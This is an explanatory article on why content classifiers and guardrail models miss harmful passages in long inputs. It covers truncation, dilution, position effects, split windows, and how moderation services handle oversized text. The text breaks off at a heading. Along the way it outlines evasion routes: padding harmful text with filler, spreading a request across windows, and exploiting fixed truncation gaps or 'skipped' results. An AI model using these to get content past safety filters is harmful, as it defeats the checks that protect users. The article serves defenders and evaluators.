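# How truncation, length and position affect content classifiers on long inputs

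## How can a content classifier miss part of a long input?

A content classifier is a program that scores text, images, audio or video for harmful or prohibited content. If the score is high enough, the program flags the input, and a person or another program then removes it, blocks it or examines it more closely. Social media companies run content classifiers on what their users upload, and chatbot companies run them on users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. Many chatbot companies use a guardrail model, which is a language model trained or instructed to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

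Content classifiers have more difficulty with long inputs than short ones. A pasted report may contain one dangerous paragraph among fifty harmless pages, and a two-hour recording may contain ten seconds of prohibited material. The classifier can miss that part because it never processed it, or because it processed the whole input and still gave it a low score. Both failures look the same from outside, since nothing gets flagged, but they need different fixes.

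### Known material and new material

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, separate systems that match content from systems that classify it. A matching system checks whether an upload is a copy of something in a database. It uses fingerprints, or hashes, which are compact signatures computed from each known item. Cryptographic hashes work poorly for this because changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different hash. Perceptual fingerprints instead record features that a person would notice, such as the corners in an image or the frequencies in a sound over time, so a slightly altered copy still gets a similar fingerprint.

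After a gunman live-streamed an attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours, according to Gorwa and colleagues. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of these uploads automatically and shared fingerprints of some 800 versions with other companies. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026), a notice from the British communications regulator, now adds the method to the measures that certain sites and apps should take against intimate images shared without consent.

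Matching can only recognise material that someone has already catalogued. A new threat has no fingerprint in any database, so a classifier has to judge it from patterns learned on labelled examples. Classifiers that work this way miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of mistake

The threshold is the score above which the system flags an input. Suppose that a classifier checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 are harmful, with these (invented) results:

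| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 99 / (99 + 9,801) = 1%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when harmful inputs are rare, according to Google's machine learning course. The classifier in the table classifies 98.8% of the documents correctly, while one that never flagged anything would get 99% right.

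Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful inputs through, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for a small classifier that detects attacks on chatbots, reports 97.5% recall on English text at a 1% false positive rate.

### The input limit

Language models read text as tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Every model has an input limit, the most tokens it can read in one pass. BERT, a 2018 language model that became a common base for text classifiers, has a limit of 512. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* that two of those go to markers the software adds, which leaves 510 for the text. The simplest remedy for a longer text is truncation, which *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for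 Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) describes as removing the excess tokens.

A classifier with a 512-token limit reads about 17% of a 3,000-token document, and the other 2,490 tokens have no effect on the score. Of the Chinese news articles that Sun and colleagues used, 46% exceeded this limit. The longest had 47,988 tokens, of which BERT could read about 1%.

Changing the threshold can't fix misses caused by truncation. If the classifier keeps only the start of a document and cuts off a harmful paragraph that begins at token 1,500, the document gets the same score it would get if that paragraph were a recipe. A threshold low enough to flag this document would also flag every harmless document with the same opening.

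### Four ways to lose a harmful passage

The classifier may never receive part of the input, because the text was truncated or the video was sampled. For example, a system that checks one video frame every ten seconds can skip a three-second scene entirely.

A classifier can also read a harmful passage and still miss it because the harmless remainder outweighs it, which is called dilution. The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that scores each token and takes the mean. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do this in the simplest of their probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they monitor. Suppose 60 harmful tokens score 0.9 each and harmless tokens score 0.05. In a message of 120 tokens, the mean is 0.475. In a document of 3,000 tokens with the same 60 harmful tokens, it is 0.067, barely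 above the 0.05 of a harmless text. Taking the maximum instead would give 0.9 both times, but then a single misjudged token could flag a whole book. Guardrail models have no such explicit average, yet in *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of them on inputs of up to 32,768 words and attribute most of the recall lost on long inputs to dilution.

The position of a harmful passage can affect whether a model catches it, even when the proportion of harmful text stays the same. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the models on average caught harmful passages more often at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle.

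Finally, a system may split the input into windows, segments that it classifies one at a time, and miss harmful meaning that only appears when they are read together. A question can fall in one window and its answer in the next, with neither objectionable alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guardrail model from the company Astroware AI, describes how someone can do this deliberately by spreading a request across the text so that each region looks safe. Overlapping windows help when a passage crosses a boundary, but they help less when its pieces are far apart.

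An evaluator can usually tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time, starting by replacing the harmful passage with harmless text of the same length. If the score does not change, the classifier never read the passage. If the score changes but stays below the threshold, the evaluator can remove harmless text to test for dilution, or keep the length fixed and move the passage to test for position. If the system splits the input into windows, running the separated pieces through the classifier together shows whether the split caused the miss.

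### Which part to keep

A developer who has to truncate an input can keep the start, the end, or some of each. Sun and colleagues compared the three options by classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative and Chinese news from Sogou by topic. The unread ranges below are for the 3,000-token document.

| Part kept | Tokens left unread | Error rate, IMDb | Error rate, Sogou |
|---|---|---|---|
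| First 510 | 511 to 3,000 | 5.63% | 2.58% |
| Last 510 | 1 to 2,490 | 5.44% | 3.17% |
| First 128 and last 382 | 129 to 2,618 | 5.42% | 2.43% |

Keeping both ends of the text worked best on both collections, which fits Sun and colleagues' reasoning that an article's key information is usually at its beginning and end. But the differences are small. On IMDb, the best and worst choices differ by about 50 reviews out of 25,000, partly because only 13% of the reviews needed truncation.

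Results differ on other datasets. Mutasodirin and Prasojo (2024), in *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT*, got their best results on Indonesian news by keeping the start of the text, and summaries made of extracted sentences came second. *DocBERT* (2019) reports that a shorter input limit hurt performance only slightly on Reuters news but greatly on IMDb reviews, where BERT did worse than a much smaller network of an older type when it read only 256 tokens. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) notes that key information sometimes lies beyond the first 512 tokens, and adds up to 512 more from sentences chosen either by a ranking algorithm or at random. The ranking could easily work poorly for moderation, because a method that favours sentences typical of the document will tend to pass over one that is out of place.

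All of these experiments concern topic, sentiment or similar categories. A film review tends to show its opinion in many places, but a harmful passage may appear in only one. If a 100-token passage is equally likely to start anywhere in the 3,000-token document, keeping the first 510 tokens captures all of it about 14% of the time. Keeping the first 128 and last 382 captures all of it about 11% of the time, because the passage can now be cut off at two points instead of one. Any fixed rule also leaves a gap that someone can learn, as *HaloGuard 1.0* warns, because dropping the start loses earlier context and dropping the end loses the most recent content.

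How much truncation hurts a classifier depends on where the evidence lies in the input. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines kNNGuard, which compares a prompt with 100 stored examples, half of them acceptable, and scores it by the ones it most resembles. kNNGuard does this twice, once using the internal state of a language model that has read the whole prompt, and once using a small text encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. On harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, truncation did little damage because the harmful subject ran through the whole text, making the first, middle and last 256 tokens about equally informative.

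The other task was to check an answer against a source passage. The passage came first, so truncation removed the question and answer from 61–66% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long and from all longer inputs. No encoder could have checked the missing answers, but truncation does not explain all of the failure, because this encoder performed close to chance even on short inputs that it could read in full.

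### Why limits exist

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare the tokens of an input with one another. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length, so 3,000 tokens need about 34 times as many as 512. *BERT* (2018) calls longer sequences disproportionately expensive for this reason. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but the computing still costs money. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that checking every interaction with a second language model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service.

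Delay matters too, because a check on a prompt normally has to finish before the chatbot starts to answer. Meta reports that its classifier takes 92.4 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on a data-centre chip. Covering the 3,000-token document would take six passes, or more than half a second if they ran one after another. Running them in parallel, as Meta advises, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing required. A smaller version of the classifier takes 19.3 milliseconds, but its recall at the same false positive rate is 88.7% instead of 97.5%.

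Training data also keep length limits low. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long inputs took more than ten times the resources for similar results, so they trained only on shorter inputs and looked for probe designs that would still work on long ones.

### The length a model accepts and the length it knows

A model's stated limit is the length at which the software stops accepting text, and it doesn't show that the model works well up to that length. BERT accepts 512 tokens, but its developers ran 90% of its initial training on sequences of 128. HaloGuard's training pipeline capped inputs at 1,200 tokens, but the HaloGuard report's example of classifying a long document uses windows of 4,096.

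Test sets are also biased toward short inputs. Chen and colleagues drew on 17 safety benchmarks that developers commonly use to compare guardrail models, and the average prompt length ranged from about 8 to 182 words across them. Prompts this short fit easily within even a 512-token limit, so the benchmarks barely test the effects of truncation or dilution.

Ronchetti's audit shows how much the mismatch can matter when nothing is cut. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The half of kNNGuard that reads the whole prompt averaged 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens but only 0.554 on those over 1,000. The encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens did better on the same long prompts, scoring between 0.758 and 0.811. Much of the problem was that the stored examples were all short. When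 Ronchetti compared long prompts with longer examples, the score of the half that reads the whole prompt rose from 0.554 to 0.722 without retraining.

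## What do moderation services do with text over their limit?

Many developers send text to a moderation service from a company such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon or OpenAI instead of running a content classifier themselves. The service runs the classifier and returns a result. If a text exceeds the input limit, the developer knows only what the response includes about how the service handled the excess.

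### Five ways to handle the excess

The 3,000-token document from the previous section has a harmful paragraph that begins at token 1,500. If an application sends this document to a service whose classifier reads 512 tokens, a carelessly written application could misinterpret any of the service's possible responses.

| What the service does | What the application receives | The careless conclusion |
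|---|---|---|
| Cuts the text silently | An ordinary low score | The document is harmless |
| Returns an error | An error message and no score | The service flagged nothing, so the document can go through |
| Skips the excess and reports it | A "skipped" result | "Skipped" is not a match, so the document can go through |
| Splits the text automatically | One combined result | The classifier judged the document as a whole |
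| Reads the text as a stream | Several results, one after another | The first results were clean, so the rest will be too |

Silent truncation leaves no trace in the response, so a developer can catch it only by counting the tokens before sending the text. In 2025, Microsoft's groundedness detection, which checks whether source material supports a chatbot's answer, had a fault with a similar effect. J C (2025) reported in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* that a 750-character text gave the expected result, but adding one character changed it from true to false. The documented limit was 7,500 characters, and no error appeared until the text reached 7,501. A Microsoft moderator confirmed the bug but gave no cause, so it may not have been truncation. Whatever the cause, results that looked normal were unreliable over nine-tenths of the permitted range.

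An error is safer because nobody can mistake it for a score, but a developer can still handle it badly. *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example in which the service accepted the first 5,999 characters of a real chatbot conversation but rejected the first 6,000 with a message about exceeding the rate limit. Retrying after five minutes made no difference. Participants disagreed about whether the length, the text encoding or the rate limit caused the error, and one had sent 2.5 million tokens without an error.

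One team removed the last 10% of the text each time the service returned an error. This replaces a visible error with silent truncation by the application, and three rounds remove 27% of the text. The developer who started the thread found a better workaround, because it classifies all of the text. It splits the text in half, classifies each half and keeps the higher score in each category.

Some software splits the text automatically. A participant in the same thread recalled that OpenAI's earlier documentation described the service doing this internally and reporting the highest score. RageAgainstThePixel's software library for OpenAI's services lets the application set the size of the pieces and how far they overlap. The library sends the pieces one at a time, stops at the first one flagged, and returns only true or false. When it returns "true", later pieces may also be harmful, because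 the library doesn't check them. A result of "false" means that no single piece was flagged, which is weaker than a judgement on the whole text.

Streaming suits chatbot replies, which a language model produces a little at a time. An Amazon tutorial, republished as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024), collects the reply into batches of about 1,000 characters, checks each batch and stops the reply if one fails. The batches are that size because Amazon bills in units of 1,000 characters, so a batch of 600 costs as much as a full one. The tutorial recommends carrying context over from one batch to the next, but its sample code does not do this.

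With any stream, a user may already have read the early batches when a later one fails moderation. OpenAI can return moderation scores alongside a generated reply, but if the reply is streamed, the scores arrive only once the full text is available. An application that displays the text as it arrives will therefore have shown all of it before receiving any scores.

### Model Armor, 2025 to 2026

Google's Model Armor screens prompts and replies for companies that build on language models. It launched in February 2025, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record how its limits have changed since then.

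| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | All filters support up to 2,000 tokens |
| 28 July 2025 | The prompt-injection filter supports 10,000 tokens; longer texts with no match get a "skipped" result |
| 27 September 2025 | Model Armor skips files and texts over 4 MB |
| 12 May 2026 | Streaming becomes available as a preview |
| 10 July 2026 | Streaming becomes generally available |
| 25 August 2026 | The filters for prompt injection, harmful content and child sexual abuse material support 65,536 tokens |

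Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a text to take control of the language model that reads it. The same filter also looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety rules.

Google Cloud warned in an early, undated overview that detection was less accurate for texts over the limit and that the service returned no error for them. The overview lists limits of 2,000 tokens for prompt injection and 10,000 for harmful content, but the May 2025 release note lists 2,000 for every filter. If the release note was right, a developer relying on the overview could have sent 8,000 tokens to the harmful-content filter and believed that it had processed them all.

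Since the July 2025 change, a Google Cloud filter that finds a match in the part it reads reports the match, however long the text is. If it finds nothing, it returns "no match" for a text within the limit and "skipped" for a longer one, which shows that it didn't read the whole text. The filter for sensitive data, such as personal details, at first returned "skipped" for every text over its limit, but Google Cloud later applied the same rule to all the filters.

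Suppose the filter reads a 12,000-token document from the start, and the only harmful passage begins at token 11,000. Under the overview's description, the application would have received an ordinary result. After July 2025 it would have received "skipped", and since 25 August 2026 the filter can read the passage. The new limit is about 33 times the May 2025 limit. But as with kNNGuard, reading a long text in full does not guarantee a reliable result, and the August note includes no detection rates for texts this long.

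A "skipped" result can even hide a match. Customers can write exclusion rules to suppress known false alarms, but according to Google Cloud these rules cover only the first 130,000 tokens. If a filter finds a match in a longer text and no rule covers the match in that first part, Model Armor returns "skipped" instead of "match" because it could not apply the rules to the full text. Google describes this as a safety measure, and it is one if the application holds skipped texts for further checks. An application that lets them through would pass a text in which the filter had already found a match.

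Texts also get skipped for reasons other than length. Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if the language the application specified differed from the one it detected. The safest rule is to let a text through only on an explicit "no match" and hold everything else. Code that checks for only one skip label could miss a skip, because the label is SKIP_DETECTION in the release notes and EXECUTION_SKIPPED on the current quotas page. The message returned with the label gives the reason for the skip, so the application can tell whether the text was too long.

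According to its quotas page, Model Armor has no token limit for streaming in real-time mode, but the usual limits apply in buffered mode. Model Armor also checks web addresses for malicious sites, but it scans only the first 256 in a text, so a document with 300 links would have 44 unchecked. The page describes a "skipped" result for token limits but not for the web address limit.

### Limits in other services

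Other companies publish less about what happens to text over the limit. The table draws on Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2*, OpenAI's *Create moderation* and AWS's *Quotas*. *Quotas* covers an interface for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails.

| Classifier or service | Documented limit for one text | Documented handling of longer texts |
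|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety, harmful text | 10,000 characters | Advice to split them |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | Advice to split them and scan the pieces in parallel |
| Mistral Moderation 2 | 128K tokens | None given |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | None given | None given |
| Amazon Bedrock, InvokeGuardrailChecks | None given | None given |

Limits can differ within one service too. Microsoft's overview, written when several of these features were still in preview, lists a limit of 10,000 characters for the harmful-text check but only 1,000 for the check that looks for copied song lyrics and articles. Groundedness detection accepts up to 55,000 characters of source material but only 7,500 characters of the answer being checked. An application that sends the same long text to every feature therefore has to split it differently for each.

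Developers download and run Prompt Guard 2 themselves, so their own code determines what happens to text over its 512-token limit. In *Any suggestions to handle longer text?*, a GitHub discussion, a user of another open-source classifier kept getting errors on texts longer than 512 tokens and considered splitting them and averaging the scores. Another participant recommended taking the maximum score instead, arguing that objectionable content in any part should disqualify the whole document. Averaging would let harmless parts dilute the score of an objectionable one, a problem that splitting could have removed.

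OpenAI's information page for *omni-moderation* lists rate limits of 10,000 tokens a minute for free users and up to 500,000 for the highest tier. These restrict how much text a customer can send in a minute, not how much the model reads at once. The page for the previous model, *text-moderation*, gives a figure of 32,768 tokens, but this is for the output.

A developer also can't infer performance on long documents from the published test results. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) breaks results down by harm category but not by length, and the test data include tweets and Reddit comments.

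Amazon's documentation also focuses on volume. The 2024 tutorial gives a default limit of 25 text units a second, or about 25,000 characters. It advises developers to split longer text, starting with pieces of 12 units, and send the pieces one after another. It also warns that a critical passage could be split between two pieces. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports an increase to 200 units a second, which lets developers send more text at once and split it less often. The announcement doesn't show that detection on long texts improved.

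Unlike most of the other services, Bedrock reports how much text it checked. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) shows that the response includes two character counts, "guarded" and "total". AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines them only briefly and does not explain why they might differ. Still, an application can compare the two and hold any text for which "guarded" is smaller than "total".

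The newer InvokeGuardrailChecks interface, introduced in June 2026, reports coverage less directly. According to AWS's *Using the API*, its response gives the number of text units that each check evaluated. A 30,000-character document should come to about 30 units, so a much lower number would suggest that part of it went unchecked. The response also has a field named "truncated", but only for the sensitive-information check. The interface blocks nothing itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that it returns scores and that the developer's application decides whether to block, pass, retry or log. An application that ignores the coverage figures therefore has no other safeguard against unchecked text.

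### Characters and tokens

Some of these limits count characters and others count tokens, and the number of tokens per character depends on the language. Google's figure of about four characters per token is for English. In the OpenAI forum thread, the error message for a 6,872-character text containing Chinese gave a count of 23,427 tokens. That is 3.4 tokens per character, about 14 times the English rate. Korean conversations made up 0.51% of the developer's dataset but 66% of the errors.

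The user in the GitHub discussion had the same problem. A length check in the user's code showed fewer than 512 for Mandarin texts, but the classifier's own count was above the limit. An application that cuts English text every 2,000 characters will usually stay within 512 tokens, but at the rate in the OpenAI thread, 512 tokens would hold only about 150 characters, so most of each 2,000-character piece would be over the limit. The rate varies between models, so the reliable method is to count with the classifier's own tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens).

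### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets content through when a check does not finish, and it fails closed if it blocks that content. This choice also applies to outages and timeouts, not just overlong inputs. Developers often make it in a gateway, a program between an application and the language models it uses.

According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, the LiteLLM gateway sends prompts and attached documents to Model Armor before they reach the language model. By default, it blocks the whole request if it can't scan an attached document, but two settings change this.

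| Attachment | Default | With `fail_on_error` turned off | With `skip_unscannable_attachments` turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document over 4 MB | Blocked | Passes unscanned | Blocked |
| Link to a file, without its contents | Blocked | Passes unscanned | Passes unscanned |
| Document that Model Armor fails to scan because of an error | Blocked | Passes unscanned | Blocked |

The narrower setting exists because many applications send links instead of files, which leaves the gateway with no contents to scan. Turning off `fail_on_error` would let those links through, but it would also let through every oversized document and everything sent during an outage.

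Overlong text can trigger the same rule. Some language models call outside tools, such as a search engine, and LiteLLM can scan the results before the model reads them. If a result is too large for Model Armor to scan fully, LiteLLM treats Model Armor's "skipped" response as an error and withholds the result, unless the developer has chosen to fail open.

Failing closed protects only against failures that the gateway detects. Images attached to a prompt pass through LiteLLM's Model Armor check unscanned even under the default settings, because the gateway does not submit them for scanning, so no error occurs. There is also a monitoring mode that records results without blocking anything.

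Scanners on the same gateway can have different defaults for when a check fails. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* lists blocking as the default when the Palo Alto Networks scanner is unavailable. LiteLLM's *Prompt Security* describes another scanner, which by default lets the original file through if the check times out. A developer who switches scanners could change how the application fails without meaning to.

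Some services leave the choice to each application. In Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the `block_on_error` setting determines whether a request goes ahead when the moderation check fails. OpenAI's combined service still generates the reply in that case but returns an error object in place of the scores, and its sample code stops when it finds that object. Code that only checks whether the "flagged" value is true, and treats a missing value as false, would let unchecked text through even if no one had chosen that behavior.

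The usual argument for failing open is that it keeps the service running. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide to the AISIX gateway, recommends failing closed when strict enforcement matters more than availability. In an outage, this is a real trade-off, because failing closed blocks every request, including harmless ones, until the moderation service recovers.

Overlong text is a different problem because it will still be over the limit on a later attempt. Suppose that 100 of an application's 10,000 documents exceed the limit and one of those 100 is harmful. Failing closed blocks the 99 harmless documents too, every time someone submits them. Failing open lets the harmful one through unless the filter flags the part it reads.

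An application can avoid both outcomes by retrying after a timeout and splitting the text after a length error or a "skipped" result. To do this, it needs a response that gives the reason for the failure. The rate-limit message in the OpenAI thread did not help with that, since its instructions were to wait a few seconds and try again. Amazon's tutorial suggests a human reviewer or a second language model as a fallback for cases its guardrail misses, and the same fallback could take the documents that remain unchecked after splitting.

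## Why does added harmless text weaken detection?

Raising the input limit lets a classifier read a harmful paragraph that truncation would have removed, but the harmless pages around that paragraph can still lower the score below the threshold. Chen and colleagues measured this dilution by placing short, labelled samples inside long stretches of Wikipedia text and checking whether guardrail models still gave the correct label.

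### Short samples in long texts

The samples were prompts and chatbot replies, already labeled safe or unsafe, from 17 safety benchmarks. Chen and colleagues surrounded them with filler to make inputs of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. Each length had 2,200 harmful inputs and 1,600 harmless ones.

To make the filler, the researchers cut text from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles into chunks of up to 2,048 characters. They ran several guardrail models on every chunk and discarded any that at least one model flagged. The remaining filler is unlikely to be harmful, but this filtering also makes the harmless inputs unusually easy to classify correctly. The filtering models came from the same list as the models under test, so some of the tested models had already classified the filler as harmless. Real documents contain harmless passages that look suspicious, and would probably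 cause more false alarms.

Averaged over all 15 rows of the results table, recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768. Accuracy on harmless inputs barely changed, with an average gain of 1.3 percentage points in the table, although the paper's text reports a loss of the same size. The table has 15 rows for 13 models because two versions of Qwen3Guard can output "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", so each has a strict row and a loose row.

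The average covers very different models. In this selection, "unreadable" is the share of all outputs that contained no usable verdict.

| Model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False positive rate, 256 → 32,768 words | Unreadable, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% | 0.0% |
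| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% | 0.0% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 7.9% → 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.4% → 1.4% | 0.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% | 39.7% |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard had similar recall on short inputs, so a test at 256 words would not have predicted which one would fail on longer inputs. PolyGuard had the highest recall at 256 words and still had 87% at 4,096 words, but between 4,096 and 32,768 words it stopped detecting more than a third of the harmful inputs. Llama Guard 4 already missed nearly half of the harmful samples at 256 words, so length explains only part of its poor result.

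Chen and colleagues call the fall in recall monotonic (it never reverses), which is true of the average but not of three models. Recall for NemotronGuard V2 falls to 17.1% at 4,096 words and then rises to 25.1%, while recall for NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 rises by less than three points between 16,384 and 32,768 words.

### Unreadable verdicts and false alarms

A guardrail model generates its verdict as text, and on long inputs some models produced text that the test software could not interpret. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as wrong, so it was a miss if the input was harmful and a false alarm if it was harmless.

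Unreadable outputs matter most for WildGuard, which produced 1,509 of them at 32,768 words and correctly flagged only 2 of the 2,200 harmful inputs. Even if all of these outputs came from harmful inputs, WildGuard called another 689 harmful inputs safe, so unreadable outputs can't explain all of its missed detections. GPT-OSS-Safeguard missed 326 more harmful inputs at 32,768 words than at 256, and it produced 247 unreadable outputs, which could account for up to three-quarters of the additional misses.

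If an application can't read a guardrail model's verdict, it may let the input through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). The same model could therefore catch more or less harmful text in use than its recall in the table suggests.

The false positive rate helps show how well a model can still tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. At 32,768 words, NemotronGuard V2 flagged 25% of the harmful inputs and 15% of the harmless ones. In all 11 rows with less than 1% unreadable outputs, the false positive rate fell as the text grew longer. The filler seems to push scores towards "safe" whether or not the sample is harmful. If so, a lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of the misses, though it could not recover those caused by truncation. It would recover less if harmful and harmless inputs had also become harder to tell apart, as Ronchetti found for the half of kNNGuard that reads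 the whole prompt.

### Is it dilution or length?

Adding filler makes the text longer and reduces the harmful share. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs by repeating each harmful sample until it filled the target length. These inputs are as long as the ones with filler, but all of their text is harmful. A 40-word sample needs about 820 copies to fill 32,768 words.

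| What fills the text | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the harmful sample | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

These averages count each of the 13 models once, using the strict setting for the two Qwen3Guard models. If the effects add up, dilution accounts for about two-thirds of the loss (about 33 of 51 points), and something connected with length accounts for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that some inputs may exceed the length a model can handle, or place words at positions beyond those covered in its training.

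The split is approximate because a document made of hundreds of copies of one paragraph is unusual. Repetition gives the model many chances to detect the harmful content, which could make the effect of length look smaller than it is. It could also cause errors in a model that would have handled an ordinary text of the same length correctly.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the inputs with filler by the harmful sample's share of the words. When the sample made up at least half of the text, the models caught 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful replies. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% of the prompts and 33.6% of the replies. This pattern fits dilution, but the inputs with the smallest harmful share are also the longest, so the repeated-sample control is needed to separate dilution from the effect of length.

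Exceeding the input limit does not explain the worst result either. WildGuard is built on Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has a stated limit of 32,000 tokens, and 32,768 English words usually exceed that. But WildGuard's recall had already dropped to 13.7% at 4,096 words, far below the limit.

Researchers disagree about how much length matters by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between a question and the information needed to answer it. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank space as filler, and when they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it.

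Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects to the masking test because masked words still take up positions. The model therefore receives a few words separated by an enormous gap, which is unlike anything in its training. Liu tested this by having a small model find a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of text. Masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy.

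Liu's objection doesn't apply to the repeated-sample control, where all the text is visible and there are no gaps. The 18-point loss there is therefore better evidence than a masking test that length can hurt a guardrail model. But Liu's result is also hard to reconcile with dilution, because if a small model can find a code in 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text, a guardrail model should be able to find a harmful paragraph in the same amount.

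### How attention spreads over a longer text

Part of the answer lies in how a transformer divides its attention. As it processes a token, it gives a score to every token it can attend to. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and exp(sᵢ) can be thought of as its weight. No weight is ever zero, so even an irrelevant token gets a small share. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) note in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that adding a token under softmax therefore always reduces the shares of the existing ones.

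Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens, each with ten times the weight of a harmless token. If each harmless token has a weight of 1, the passage has a total weight of 100 × 10 = 1,000. With 156 harmless tokens, the passage gets 1,000 / 1,156 = 87% of the attention. With 31,900 harmless tokens, it gets 1,000 / 32,900 = 3%, although the passage and its weights are the same.

| Total tokens | Harmless tokens | Attention on the harmful passage | Weight per harmful token needed to keep 87% |
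|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 156 | 87% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 53% | 58 |
| 4,000 | 3,900 | 20% | 250 |
| 32,000 | 31,900 | 3% | 2,045 |

The last column shows how much a model would have to compensate. At 32,000 tokens, each harmful token would need about 2,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Because weights are exponentials of scores, the gap between their scores would have to rise from 2.3 to 7.6. In general, the gap must grow with the logarithm of the amount of harmless text.

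Models can't widen the gap without limit. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if scores stay between fixed bounds, each token's share of attention must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. They also measured the scores in two of Google's Gemma models as these read a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. Each model has many attention heads, which calculate their own scores. In the average head, the highest and lowest scores differed by 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one.

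A gap of 2.3 fits easily within those ranges, so the example's tenfold weight is realistic. A gap of 7.6 is wider than the range in an average head. Some heads had much wider ranges, up to 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger, so a few heads might still attend mainly to a short passage even when most do not.

This also helps explain Liu's result. The question in Liu's task specifies what to look for, such as the secret code of the river, and the text contains a sentence with almost the same words. That sentence can get a very high score, which leaves random words or numbers with little weight. When Liu replaced the filler with similar sentences about other codes, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Accuracy in Liu's task depends much more on how strongly other text competes with the relevant sentence than on the number of tokens.

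A guardrail model has no such sentence to match. Its instructions describe broad kinds of harm, and the harmful passage may share no words with them. Added harmless text, such as ten pages about medieval bridges, probably takes attention away from the harmful passage and also gives the model evidence that the document is safe.

A comparison between two kinds of filler supports this reading. Chen and colleagues padded one version of each sample with random Wikipedia chunks and another with chunks on a similar topic. Average recall was between 1.7 and 4.5 points higher with the related filler at every length. It should have been lower if similarity were the main problem, as in Liu's task. Chen and colleagues suggest that text on the same subject as the harmful sample keeps the model sensitive to risk.

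### From attention to the verdict

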